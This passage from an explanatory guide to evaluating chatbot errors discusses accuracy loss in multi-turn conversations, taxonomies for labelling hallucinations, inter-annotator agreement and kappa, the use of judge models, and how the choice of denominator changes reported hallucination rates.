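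Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations fail. The simulated users gave out facts one at a time, which real users don't usually do, but they couldn't give up, change their minds or misunderstand, as real users do. A program could score the answers to every task, so the results may not apply to creative writing or advice.

The measured loss also depends on which single-turn score is used as the baseline. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used 750 questions that require several facts, and found that for some systems much of the loss appeared as soon as the researchers reworded the question into clues, before any conversation. In *SCB* (2026), a test of chatbots that speak, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% over several turns, which was better than its 70.0% on the original questions but worse than its 81.6%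 on the reworded questions in one turn.

### Tests of newer models

The problem has since shrunk. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test with newer models, accuracy fell by 33% instead of 39%. The biggest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10–20%.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) made the simulated user less orderly by having it reveal details, revise them and switch tasks. For example, the user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the place to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. Every conversation ended with the original task, so the researchers could use its existing answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two models solved when given the whole task at once and after six such changes.

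| Task | GPT 5.5, at once | GPT 5.5, after changes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, at once | Gemini 3.1 Pro, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0 | 80.5 | 98.0 | 82.0 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Search | 65.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 | 40.0 |
| Software repair | 86.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

Three other models fell to zero on software repair, though not necessarily because they had all lost track of the user. Tack and colleagues explain that several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 actions per turn, mostly searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2, which had a limit of 200, solved 76% of the tasks in both conditions.

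A user can also confuse a model by considering a change and deciding against it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, give the example of a user who is buying four bags, suggests two, and then stays with four. The right total is still $300, but a model may give the price of two. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 414 tasks. The average results were as follows:

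| How the model received the task | Correct |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| Over several turns | 55.4% |
| Over several turns, with two harmless clarifications | 51.0% |
| Over several turns, with a change that the user accepted | 49.9% |
| Over several turns, with a change that the user rejected | 47.4% |

Even without a multi-turn conversation, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2% when the researchers put the proposed change and its rejection in the same message as the task. Many of the new errors contained the rejected detail, which suggests that the models treated something the user had mentioned as something the user wanted.

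The large drop between one message and several turns calls for some caution. On the database tasks, five of the eight models got either 45 or 46 of 107 right over several turns, although they scored from 92.5% to 99.1% in one message. Such similar scores might mean that something in the split tasks, such as a detail that became unclear, limited all of them. On the programming tasks, however, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed at 85% or above in all four conditions with several turns.

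### Measuring drift

In most of these experiments, the model stayed on the subject and got the final answer wrong. A test of topic drift has to check the replies along the way, and one method scores how similar each reply is to the original topic. A program turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how close the lists are. This takes little computation and works on any conversation, but the essay on Ming brickmaking would probably get a high score for similarity to a question about the Great Wall. The score would fall if the user deliberately changed the subject, even if the model's replies followed the change.

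Dongre and colleagues used similarity alongside a judge model and a third measure, which compares the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1. Both receive the conversation so far, and GPT-4.1 also receives the user's original goal. At turn *t*, the divergence is

*Dₜ* = Σ *qₜ*(*y*) log [*qₜ*(*y*) / *pₜ*(*y*)],

where *qₜ*(*y*) is the probability that the tested model gives to a possible next token *y*, and *pₜ*(*y*) is the probability from GPT-4.1. If the two models make identical predictions, *Dₜ* is 0.

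In these tests, divergence levelled off as conversations got longer, contrary to the usual view that drift keeps growing. Reminding the models of the goal lowered the level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. This is encouraging, but the models were small or fairly old, and in half of the study they played the customer instead of the assistant. Divergence also measures only how much a model differs from GPT-4.1, which could itself be wrong. In one test, the user first demanded a formal academic tone and later asked for something more conversational. A model that complied with the later request would move away from the original goal, but many people would say it had done what the user asked.

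Another method is to count the instructions the chatbot still follows. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, with instructions such as avoiding all pronouns. A judge model checked every reply. When the user gave one instruction at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. When the user added instructions until there were three, it fell by 63%. Replacing an old instruction with a new one brought accuracy back to about its initial level, so conversation length alone can't explain the decline.

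This steady decline seems to conflict with the levelling off that Dongre and colleagues observed, but their test of tone and format lasted only eight turns. *SEQUOR* leaves out instructions about content and topic because they are harder to apply across different questions. A chatbot could therefore get full marks for avoiding pronouns over 50 turns even if it invented facts and ignored every question.

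Accuracy at each turn is closer to what users care about. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and a judge model scored each answer out of 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where models also use tools such as search, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up.

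A chatbot's score can fall during a conversation because it missed the question or because it got a fact wrong, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. The conversation itself may not have caused the decline, since follow-up questions may be harder and the mix of conversations changes. *ThReadMed-QA* has 238 conversations with at least three questions but only 40 with six, and patients who ask six questions may have more complicated problems. In *ToolTurns*, the judge had no access to the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked correct answers as unsupported when they reused that information.

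## Drawing up the categories and labelling answers

When an evaluator at Suspilne, the Ukrainian public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT why East Germany votes for the AfD, a far-right party, the chatbot replied with a guide to restaurants in Kyiv. An annotator limited to "factual inaccuracy", "fabrication" and "misinformation" would have no label for this answer. Adding labels solves that problem but gives annotators more chances to disagree. Evaluators therefore need to cover the errors they care about and check that annotators apply the labels consistently.

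The restaurant guide appears in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which sorts errors into 38 "failure modes" in seven groups. The toolkit lists the guide under "providing context", next to omissions.

### Starting from a list or from errors

An evaluator can take categories from earlier research and divide them further, or collect faulty answers and group the ones that seem alike.

For *HalluPeer*, a study of false claims in reviews of scientific papers, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) started with nine general types of error from earlier work, including wrong numbers and overgeneralization. Language models proposed narrower types under each one. The models then compared 86,800 pairs of types and flagged 434 that overlapped heavily, and human experts decided which of these to merge. The final tree has 265 entries. That much detail was useful because the program the researchers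 used to plant errors in real reviews needed exact instructions about what to change. When they tested whether models could name the type of error, they went back to the general types.

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built the categories in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* from errors in chatbot answers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a chatbot answered them using the papers as its source. The scientists and a developer of language models then described in their own words what was wrong with each answer. They produced 49 different descriptions, only 20 of which were used by both the scientists and the developer. For an answer about testing a set of microphones, the developer noted missing information. The scientist also saw that the answer had left out the main test, which came first and had taught the microphone team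 most of its lessons. In three two-hour meetings, the whole research team grouped the descriptions into 20 error patterns in seven categories.

The broadcasters' list combines the two approaches. It begins with four standards for a good news answer: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and proper sourcing. The failure modes under them come with examples from a study in which, according to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers.

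| Group in the toolkit | Number of failure modes | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | Out-of-date information |
| Accuracy of direct quotes | 4 | Altered quotes |
| Providing context | 3 | Irrelevant or off-topic response |
| Distinguishing opinion from fact | 2 | Opinion without a clear signpost |
| Editorialization | 1 | Misleading editorial comment in the chatbot's own voice |
| Sourcing | 14 | Invented sources or links |
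| Operational issues | 6 | Over-confident tone |

More than a third of the failure modes concern sources. That share reflects how finely broadcasters want to distinguish sourcing problems. It doesn't measure how common those problems are. The scientists' list has no category for presenting opinion as fact, but it includes failing to combine information from several papers, as when an answer discusses each paper separately instead of comparing them.

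A list of categories built from observed errors may miss errors that the source material didn't contain. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten more scientists to criticize answers about their own papers, the comments fitted the same seven categories but added three kinds of hallucination: invented equations, false technical details and false background knowledge. None of the ten reported "chronological confusion", one of the original patterns. The chatbot ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small and now old model, so some patterns may be less relevant to current systems.

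### Definitions and boundary cases

Annotators usually need more than a category name. In the toolkit, an "altered quote" is based on a real remark, like the misquoted Neil Armstrong line, while a "fabricated quote" is not. One altered quote came from ChatGPT, which quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as saying "stupid trade war" when he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". The evaluator added that several news outlets had reported Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, which is probably where the mistake came from.

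Gemini wrote that Hungary's Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, but the cited source didn't contain the phrase. The toolkit lists this as a fabricated quote, but says only that it "appears" to be one. Failing to find a phrase doesn't prove that the chatbot invented it, so the definition of a fabricated quote should specify how far annotators search before they choose that label.

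The toolkit's example of a fabricated fact is harder to accept because it could also fit two other labels. Asked about bird flu, ChatGPT said that regions such as Shropshire and parts of Dorset had set up prevention zones where poultry had to stay indoors. In fact, all of England, Scotland and Wales was in a prevention zone, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors at the time. Many annotators would call the claim a factual inaccuracy, because Shropshire and the zones are real and reliable evidence contradicts it. The BBC article that ChatGPT cited didn't contain the claim either, which matches another failure mode, "source does not contain or support claim". Without a rule for such cases, careful annotators could choose any of the three labels.

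Some categories in the scientists' list are also hard to tell apart. "Question misinterpretation" means misunderstanding the question and so giving a wrong answer, while "question redirection" means answering a related but different question. One scientist asked how a team had reconciled real-world data with simulation data, and the chatbot explained how to make simulations more realistic. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this misinterpretation, but it is also an answer to a different question. Another scientist asked how diffractive optics, which bend light with fine patterns, are made. The chatbot described their properties and uses, which the paper classes as redirection. The scientist commented that "none of it's wrong", so annotators could separate the two categories by reserving "redirection" for answers that are true.

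Writing down what doesn't count as an error also helps. The same researchers asked a chatbot how a paper's qualitative findings complemented or contradicted its quantitative ones. They had expected a point-by-point comparison, but the chatbot explained how interviews added context to survey trends. They accepted this as a reasonable reading of the question, although they marked a separate error in the answer.

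*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) gives the labelling rules for two collections of Arabic answers used in a competition for hallucination detectors. In one collection, a wrong answer that admits doubt counts as an error but not as a hallucination. In the other, any answer that contains a factually incorrect claim counts as a hallucination, so the same hesitant answer could get opposite labels. Part of the competition combined the two collections.

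An example from the competition shows why annotators need such rules. One question was when the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered "In the year 1945". Qabbani did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. An annotator who checked only the words of the answer would have marked it correct, because it never mentions Cairo. The annotators labelled it a hallucination, presumably because the model had accepted the false premise.

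### One label or several

The broadcasters' failure modes can overlap, so one answer can have several labels. When an evaluator at CBC asked ChatGPT whether Türkiye was in the EU, it linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The article doesn't exist, and the EU has no official policy with that name. The link is an invented source and also implies an invented fact.

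Martin-Boyle and colleagues also allow several labels per answer, mainly to separate wrong answers from incomplete ones. An answer can be wrong, incomplete, both or neither. A wrong answer needs checking and correcting, while an incomplete one may only need a follow-up question or a better search of the document.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin and colleagues designed neighbouring categories to overlap as little as possible and gave each false sentence a single type. This is reasonable when a program has put one known error in each sentence. But a chatbot can make several errors in one sentence or answer, and annotators who must give each answer one label have to decide which error matters most. Two annotators can then notice the same errors and still record different labels.

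Allowing several labels makes annotation less consistent, because some annotators will tick every box that might apply while others tick only the best fit. Labelling each claim separately reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a single claim, such as the link to a nonexistent article, can still fit more than one label. A workable compromise is to ask annotators for one main label and let them add others. Evaluators can then use the main labels for simple comparisons and still keep the rest.

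### Rating severity

Errors with the same label can differ greatly in importance. The toolkit gives two examples of "lack of fidelity to sources". In one, ChatGPT said that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". In the other, Gemini said that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. The first error matters a little, but someone who believed the second would misunderstand the whole policy.

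A true sentence can also mislead badly. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, only 29 of those events had enough data to tell. Climate change had therefore intensified 86% of the events that researchers could assess, while ChatGPT's wording suggests 11%. This error is labelled an omission, which sounds milder than "fabricated fact", but an omission could easily mislead a reader more.

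For these reasons, evaluators should record severity separately from the kind of error. The broadcasters did this by calling an issue "significant" if it could materially mislead the user. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers.

Rawte and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, classify each hallucination by orientation, category and degree. The orientation is a "factual mirage" if the prompt is true and a "silver lining" if the prompt is false. The category describes the content, such as a wrong number or an invented person. The degree is mild, moderate or alarming.

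Two of Rawte and colleagues' examples start from false prompts. Given the sentence "Cell phone numbers go public this month", a model wrote that a right-to-information policy would make the numbers public. They rate this answer as moderate. Given the claim that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were getting married, a model described a ceremony in California with 50 guests, where Harris's ex-husband played the saxophone. They rate this answer as alarming. They also give "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" yet another meaning, calling the first answer intrinsic and the second extrinsic because the second tells a much more detailed and persuasive story.

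Recording the orientation is useful because it shows whether the user supplied the false idea. The ratings of degree are less convincing, because in these examples they seem to follow how elaborate the story is, and more people might act on the short answer about phone numbers than on the one about the saxophone. A severity scale needs a definition that makes clear whether it measures how much was invented, how likely someone is to believe it, or the harm if they do.

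Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, object more broadly that lists of error types classify the text and ignore its effect on the reader. The same label can cover a cautiously worded falsehood that the reader notices and dismisses, which does little harm, and a confident one that the reader acts on, which may do serious harm.

Their alternative is a questionnaire for users. It has five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptiveness, and whether the chatbot responds to correction. Each topic has one positive and one negative statement, which the user rates from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). If *p* is the rating for the positive statement and *n* the rating for the negative one, the score for the topic is

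*s* = (*p* − *n*) / 4.

Suppose a user slightly disagrees that false information was easy to recognize (*p* = −1) and strongly agrees that the chatbot presented it confidently and misleadingly (*n* = 2). The score for deceptiveness is then −0.75, close to the minimum of −1. The overall score is the average of the five topic scores.

The researchers tried the questionnaire on 193 people, who each used two of five chatbots and asked some trick questions. On average, the participants scored factual accuracy at 0.34, but sources at only 0.18 and deceptiveness at 0.09. Users were therefore more bothered by how the chatbots presented information than by how often they thought it was false. The trick questions probably lowered the scores, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

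The questionnaire can't replace error labels. Readers can't report errors they don't notice, so a chatbot that deceives people will get a good score. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and say the scale measures only perceived reliability. Their objection also applies less to the broadcasters, who list "over-confident tone" as a failure mode and define a significant issue by its possible effect on the user. But the journalists had to guess what that effect would be. Asking ordinary readers what they believed after reading an answer would test this more directly and reveal errors that fooled them.

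Martin-Boyle and colleagues' experts had described some answers as "misleading", but the team dropped the word from its list of categories because many kinds of error can mislead, which makes it a consequence of an error rather than a kind. That is a good reason to leave it out of the categories and rate it separately, so that the information isn't lost.

### Measuring agreement

Before labelling a whole collection, evaluators can run a pilot in which two or more annotators label the same sample without consulting each other. Suppose two annotators each sort 100 errors into fabrications and inaccuracies, with these results:

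| | Second annotator: fabrication | Second annotator: inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: fabrication** | 20 | 15 |
| **First annotator: inaccuracy** | 15 | 50 |

The two annotators agree on 20 fabrications and 50 inaccuracies among the 100 errors, so their raw agreement is 70%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Each annotator called 35 errors fabrications and 65 inaccuracies. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "fabrication" for 0.35 × 0.35, or 12.25%, of the errors, and both would have chosen "inaccuracy" for 0.65 × 0.65, or 42.25%. Chance agreement is the sum, 54.5%.

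Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.34, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The annotators achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over chance, which is much weaker agreement than 70% suggests.

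The same raw agreement can give a very different kappa if one kind of error is rare. Suppose the annotators had agreed on 5 fabrications and 65 inaccuracies, and again split the other 30 evenly. Raw agreement would still be 70%, but chance agreement would be 68%, because both annotators would have labelled most errors as inaccuracies. Kappa would be only about 0.06.

The direction of the disagreements also matters. If the first annotator had called all 30 disputed errors fabrications and the second had called them all inaccuracies, kappa would be 0.40, only slightly better than 0.34, but the problem would be much easier to fix. The first annotator might be using "fabrication" for anything a quick search can't find, and one extra sentence in the definition could settle most of the disputes.

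Kappa measures how consistently annotators label answers, so it can be high even when the labels are wrong. For example, two annotators who both believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will both label that claim accurate.

### Revising the list

Low agreement between annotators can result from careless labelling or from categories that don't suit the errors. *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-documented example of correcting the categories, using Japanese conversations with chatbots that predate ChatGPT.

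Their earlier list was based on theory. It combined Grice's rules of conversation, including the one about relevance, with four levels at which a chatbot could break them: the single utterance, the reply, the wider conversation, and the world outside it. This gave 16 types of error. In an earlier test, agreement was only about 0.24. It may have been low because Grice was describing people who cooperate with each other, and these chatbots produced many utterances that hardly worked as conversation.

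Researchers drew up another list by writing more than 1,500 comments on chatbot errors and using a program to group similar comments into 17 types. Annotators agreed more often when labelling with these types, but the list was based on the errors chatbots made at the time and might not cover those of later chatbots.

The integrated list keeps the four levels and, at each one, separates errors that break the form of conversation from those that only get the content wrong. For instance, a user asked "What do you eat?" and the chatbot replied "I like sports." The question calls for a food and the reply doesn't name one, so this is an error of form, labelled "ignore question". Under the theory-driven list, annotators had often chosen between "non-understanding" and "unclear intention" for such replies, which meant guessing what had happened inside the program.

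Two experts and ten crowd workers then applied all three lists to 599 faulty utterances from conversations that the researchers had not used to design the new list. The table gives a version of kappa for groups of annotators.

| List | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Data-driven | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Integrated | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Because annotators could choose several labels, the researchers gave credit for partial agreement. Each annotator had a total weight of 1 for each utterance, divided equally among the labels chosen. If *wᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the weights that two annotators give to label *i*, their agreement on the utterance is

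Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ ½(*wᵢ*² + *vᵢ*²).

If one annotator chooses only "ignore question" and another chooses both "ignore question" and "unclear intention", their agreement score is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. Under a stricter measure, this would count as complete disagreement.

Annotators agreed much better after they were given the category "wrong information", which covers claims such as Bob Dylan being a member of the Beatles. Before that, they had spread some utterances over "no relevance", "unclear relation" and "lack of common sense".

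Annotators still disagreed about other answers. When a user denied falling off a concrete sea defence, one chatbot replied, "Watermelons don't grow on trees." Some annotators thought it had changed the subject, while others saw a faint connection but couldn't tell why the chatbot had said it. No definition is likely to settle cases like this, so merging the two labels might be more honest.

Alansari and colleagues report far higher kappas. For one of their collections, two annotators labelled answers from 17 models, and kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. These annotators only had to decide whether an answer was hallucinated, and they had a verified answer to compare it with, so their higher agreement doesn't mean that they were better than Higashinaka's annotators. In the other collection, which Bekhouche and colleagues labelled, agreement fell as the labels became finer. A high kappa for "hallucinated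 or not" therefore doesn't show that a chart dividing the hallucinations into types is reliable.

Clear definitions also don't guarantee that annotators will use them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics evaluate chatbot answers in three rounds, and two analysts examined how they applied the criteria. The evaluators often mixed up the criteria, for example treating correctness as depth, or relevance as consistency. When they rated the relevance of an answer about a travel schedule, one gave the lowest score because the answer had no actual train timetable. Another gave a middling score because it had no timetable or prices, and the third gave the highest score without comment. Both complaints are about missing information, not relevance.

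The evaluators also tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor. In the third round, the researchers replaced the rating scales with yes-or-no questions about errors, but the evaluators still disagreed. All three gave the same score to an answer about a law on AI in schools, which kappa would have counted as perfect agreement, but one thought the answer was out of date, one thought it was incomplete and one thought it was off-topic.

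This was a small study by one research group, and the analysts had to judge when an evaluator had confused two criteria. The questions and the forms also changed between rounds, so the study can't show which form works best. It does support asking annotators to give a reason for each label during the pilot, because the reasons reveal confusions that aren't visible in the scores.

The list of categories can change what annotators notice. Martin-Boyle and colleagues first let their ten extra scientists comment freely, then gave them a checklist based on the categories. Without the checklist, only one scientist noticed a false citation detail, which was an error in the scientist's own name. With it, eight found false citation details according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. The scientists were judging answers about their own papers, so they had the knowledge they needed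 but hadn't thought to check the references.

The checklist helped much less with errors that experts were already catching, such as misinterpretations of their papers, which all ten had noticed without it. Some of the improvement may also have come from reading the answers a second time. Still, an evaluator who asks people to "note any errors" will probably undercount invented references, and this won't show up in kappa if all the annotators miss the same ones.

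### Using judge models

Labelling by hand is slow, so many evaluators now use a judge model for most of it. A judge model can apply the same written instructions to thousands of answers at low cost. But it can share the weaknesses of the models it assesses. Müller and colleagues describe this as "using a system that hallucinates to adjudicate hallucination".

AI judges do best on simple decisions with a known answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human labels for 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. The two agreed on 95.3%, and GPT-5 mini accepted only 4 of the 873 answers that people had marked wrong. However, it rejected 83 of the 980 that people had marked right, usually because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. A chatbot that expresses reasonable doubt could therefore look less accurate than one that states everything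 flatly.

Judges are less reliable when they have to name the kind of error. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested whether models invent things when they write code, and compared a judge's labels with human labels for 138 responses. The judge agreed with the human labels on the outcome, such as a hallucination or a refusal, 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. For the 42 responses that both called hallucinations, it agreed on the finer label for the model's behaviour only 67% of the time. The 94% may be slightly too high, because the researchers re-examined their own labels wherever they differed from the judge's. Most of the disagreements involved a real software package with an invented function, which is similar to a real paper cited with the wrong authors.

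Agreement between people and an automated judge can vary with the kind of error. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) examined hallucinations in industrial tasks that several AI agents did together. The judge found 92.2% of the hallucinations that people found, but people confirmed only 79.7% of those it flagged. Overall kappa was 0.456. Kappa was at least 0.595 for errors that the judge could check against nearby text, including factual errors. It was 0.211 or lower for logical and referential errors, which required the judge to connect several steps.

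The paper suggests that the low figures partly reflect real ambiguity, since two qualified people could disagree about whether a claim was invented or wrongly inferred. That seems right, and a stronger judge wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because there is no settled label to match if people can't agree where fabrication begins.

Knowledge of the subject also matters. Lin and colleagues found that judge models failed on errors in scientific reviews when judging them required a technical understanding of the paper. General-purpose checking programs often mistook legitimate criticism for unsupported claims.

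The judge may also apply the wrong standard. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tests give the judge a short reference answer and ask whether the chatbot's answer agrees with it. The judge may then measure faithfulness to those few words when the evaluator wanted to measure factuality. The table applies both standards to the question of whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, with "No" as the reference answer.

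| Answer | Supported by the reference? | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | Yes | Yes |
| "No. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away." | No, because the reference gives no distance | Yes |
| "No. The Moon is about 38,000 kilometres away." | No | No |
| "Yes." | No | No |

The standards differ only for the correct answer that adds a true detail. A judge that follows the reference strictly will label that answer a hallucination, which penalizes chatbots for being informative.

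The researchers collected 900 answers to questions from three widely used tests, and a person labelled each answer for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81. Seven judge models then labelled the answers under different instructions. None of the automated methods, including simpler measures of word overlap, agreed with the human labels nearly as well as the two people agreed with each other.

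Asking the judges whether an answer was factually correct, instead of whether the reference supported it, improved agreement in most cases and reduced false alarms. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the size of the problem didn't depend simply on how capable the judge was, so even a capable judge needs to be told what to look for. The answers came from three small, older models, so the exact figures may differ for current chatbots, but a chatbot that writes longer answers will add more true details for a strict judge to reject.

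A judge can also be stricter than people about near misses. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) had a judge and a person label 521 details from references, such as titles and identifiers. They agreed on 80.4%, but kappa was only 0.67. When a reference gave the identifier of a paper's preprint instead of the published version, the judge marked it wrong, while the person called it a partial match because both identifiers refer to the same work. The evaluator could have prevented many of these disagreements by covering that case in the instructions.

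In the same study, a program first compared each detail with the correct reference, ignoring minor differences in form. This settled 94.1% of the details without the judge. When the researchers left out everything the judge had labelled, accuracy was higher for every model, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

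## Turning labels into error rates

An evaluator can use the same labels to report that 2% of a chatbot's claims are false or that 18% of its answers contain at least one false claim. After labelling a set of answers, the evaluator still has to decide what to count, how serious an error must be to be included, what to divide the errors by, and how to treat abstentions.

### Claims, sentences and answers

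The answer "No. The wall is only 900 kilometres long, and far too narrow to see" makes three claims in two sentences, and only the length is wrong. Its error rate is 33% by claim, 50% by sentence and 100% by answer.

Suppose every answer contains ten claims, and each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong regardless of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82, so about 18% of answers contain an error. If *r* is the error rate per claim and *n* is the number of claims in each answer, then

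share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With 30 claims per answer, the share rises to 45%. A chatbot that writes long answers can therefore look much worse than one that writes short answers, even if their claims are equally accurate. Counting by claim has the opposite weakness, because a chatbot could halve its error rate by adding one obvious truth for every claim it already makes.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often come in groups. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, the job and the date of death wrong together. In 100 answers of ten claims each, a 2% error rate per claim means 20 false claims. They could fill two answers or appear in 20 different ones, so the share of faulty answers could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. Converting between the claim error rate and the share of faulty answers requires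 knowing how the errors cluster, which is a good reason to publish both.

The rate per answer is useful when someone will act on the whole text, as with instructions for taking a medicine. It is less informative for long answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count a response such as a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, but add that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods.

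### How serious an error must be

Evaluators who rate severity also have to choose how severe an error must be to count. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this choice can matter. Its annotators read summaries by ten models and marked passages that the source text did not support. They called a passage "benign" if it was a clear addition but true or sensible enough for a reader to accept, "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination, and "unwanted" if it was clearly a hallucination and not benign. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its passages.

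The table gives the share of summaries that count as hallucinated under three thresholds, with each model's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops to seventh place because the worst problem in 21% of its summaries was a benign addition. Someone who wants a summary to stick strictly to a contract would count those additions as errors, but they might be welcome in a readable introduction to a news story.

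All these rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases. They kept passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. The figures don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary summaries, where the ranking might also be different.

A threshold can also decide whether the rest of the work counts. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a set of legal tasks in which a single "material" hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, even if everything else is right. That seems reasonable for a document that a lawyer might file in court, but it makes the scores depend heavily on how "material" is defined.

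### What to divide by

Suppose two chatbots receive the same 100 questions. Chatbot A gets 60 right and 36 wrong, and declines to answer 4. Chatbot B gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and declines 30.

| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per question | 36 of 100 = 36% | 30 of 100 = 30% | B |
| Errors per attempt | 36 of 96 = 37.5% | 30 of 70 = 42.9% | A |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 36 of 40 = 90% | 30 of 60 = 50% | B |
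| Right minus wrong | 24 | 10 | A |

All four measures are legitimate. Errors per question shows how much false information a chatbot gives out in total, and B gives out less because it answers fewer questions. Errors per attempt shows how far a user can trust an answer they have just received, and A's answers are more trustworthy. The third measure shows how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it can't answer correctly, and A nearly always gives a wrong answer. Right minus wrong treats the harm of one wrong answer as equal to the benefit of one right answer. An evaluator could also count abstentions as failures, as NewsGuard does in its broader fail rate, and A would then fail on 40% of questions and B on 60%.

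The same effect appears in real results. In the HalluLens test on Wikipedia facts, the largest Llama 3.1 model's error rate per attempt was 18 points lower than GPT-4o's. Dividing each model's errors by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly would give rates of about 17% for Llama and 92% for GPT-4o. The gap would grow to 75 points because Llama declined so many questions.

### AA-Omniscience

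Artificial Analysis publishes the third and fourth measures, in slightly modified form, for its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. They were told to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong.

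A judge model sorted the answers into four groups. One question asked for the energy content of coal coke, a fuel, to one decimal place. "24.8" was correct, "25" was partially correct, "28.0" was incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counted as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, the three main measures are:

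- **Accuracy** = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- **Hallucination rate** = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- **Omniscience Index** = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Chatbot A would have a hallucination rate of 90% and an index of 24, and chatbot B would have a rate of 50% and an index of 10. Partial answers are in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not the numerator, so a model can lower its rate by giving vague answers as well as by abstaining.

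In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49 questions in 100 and Grok 4 on about 39, a difference that accuracy scores alone don't show.

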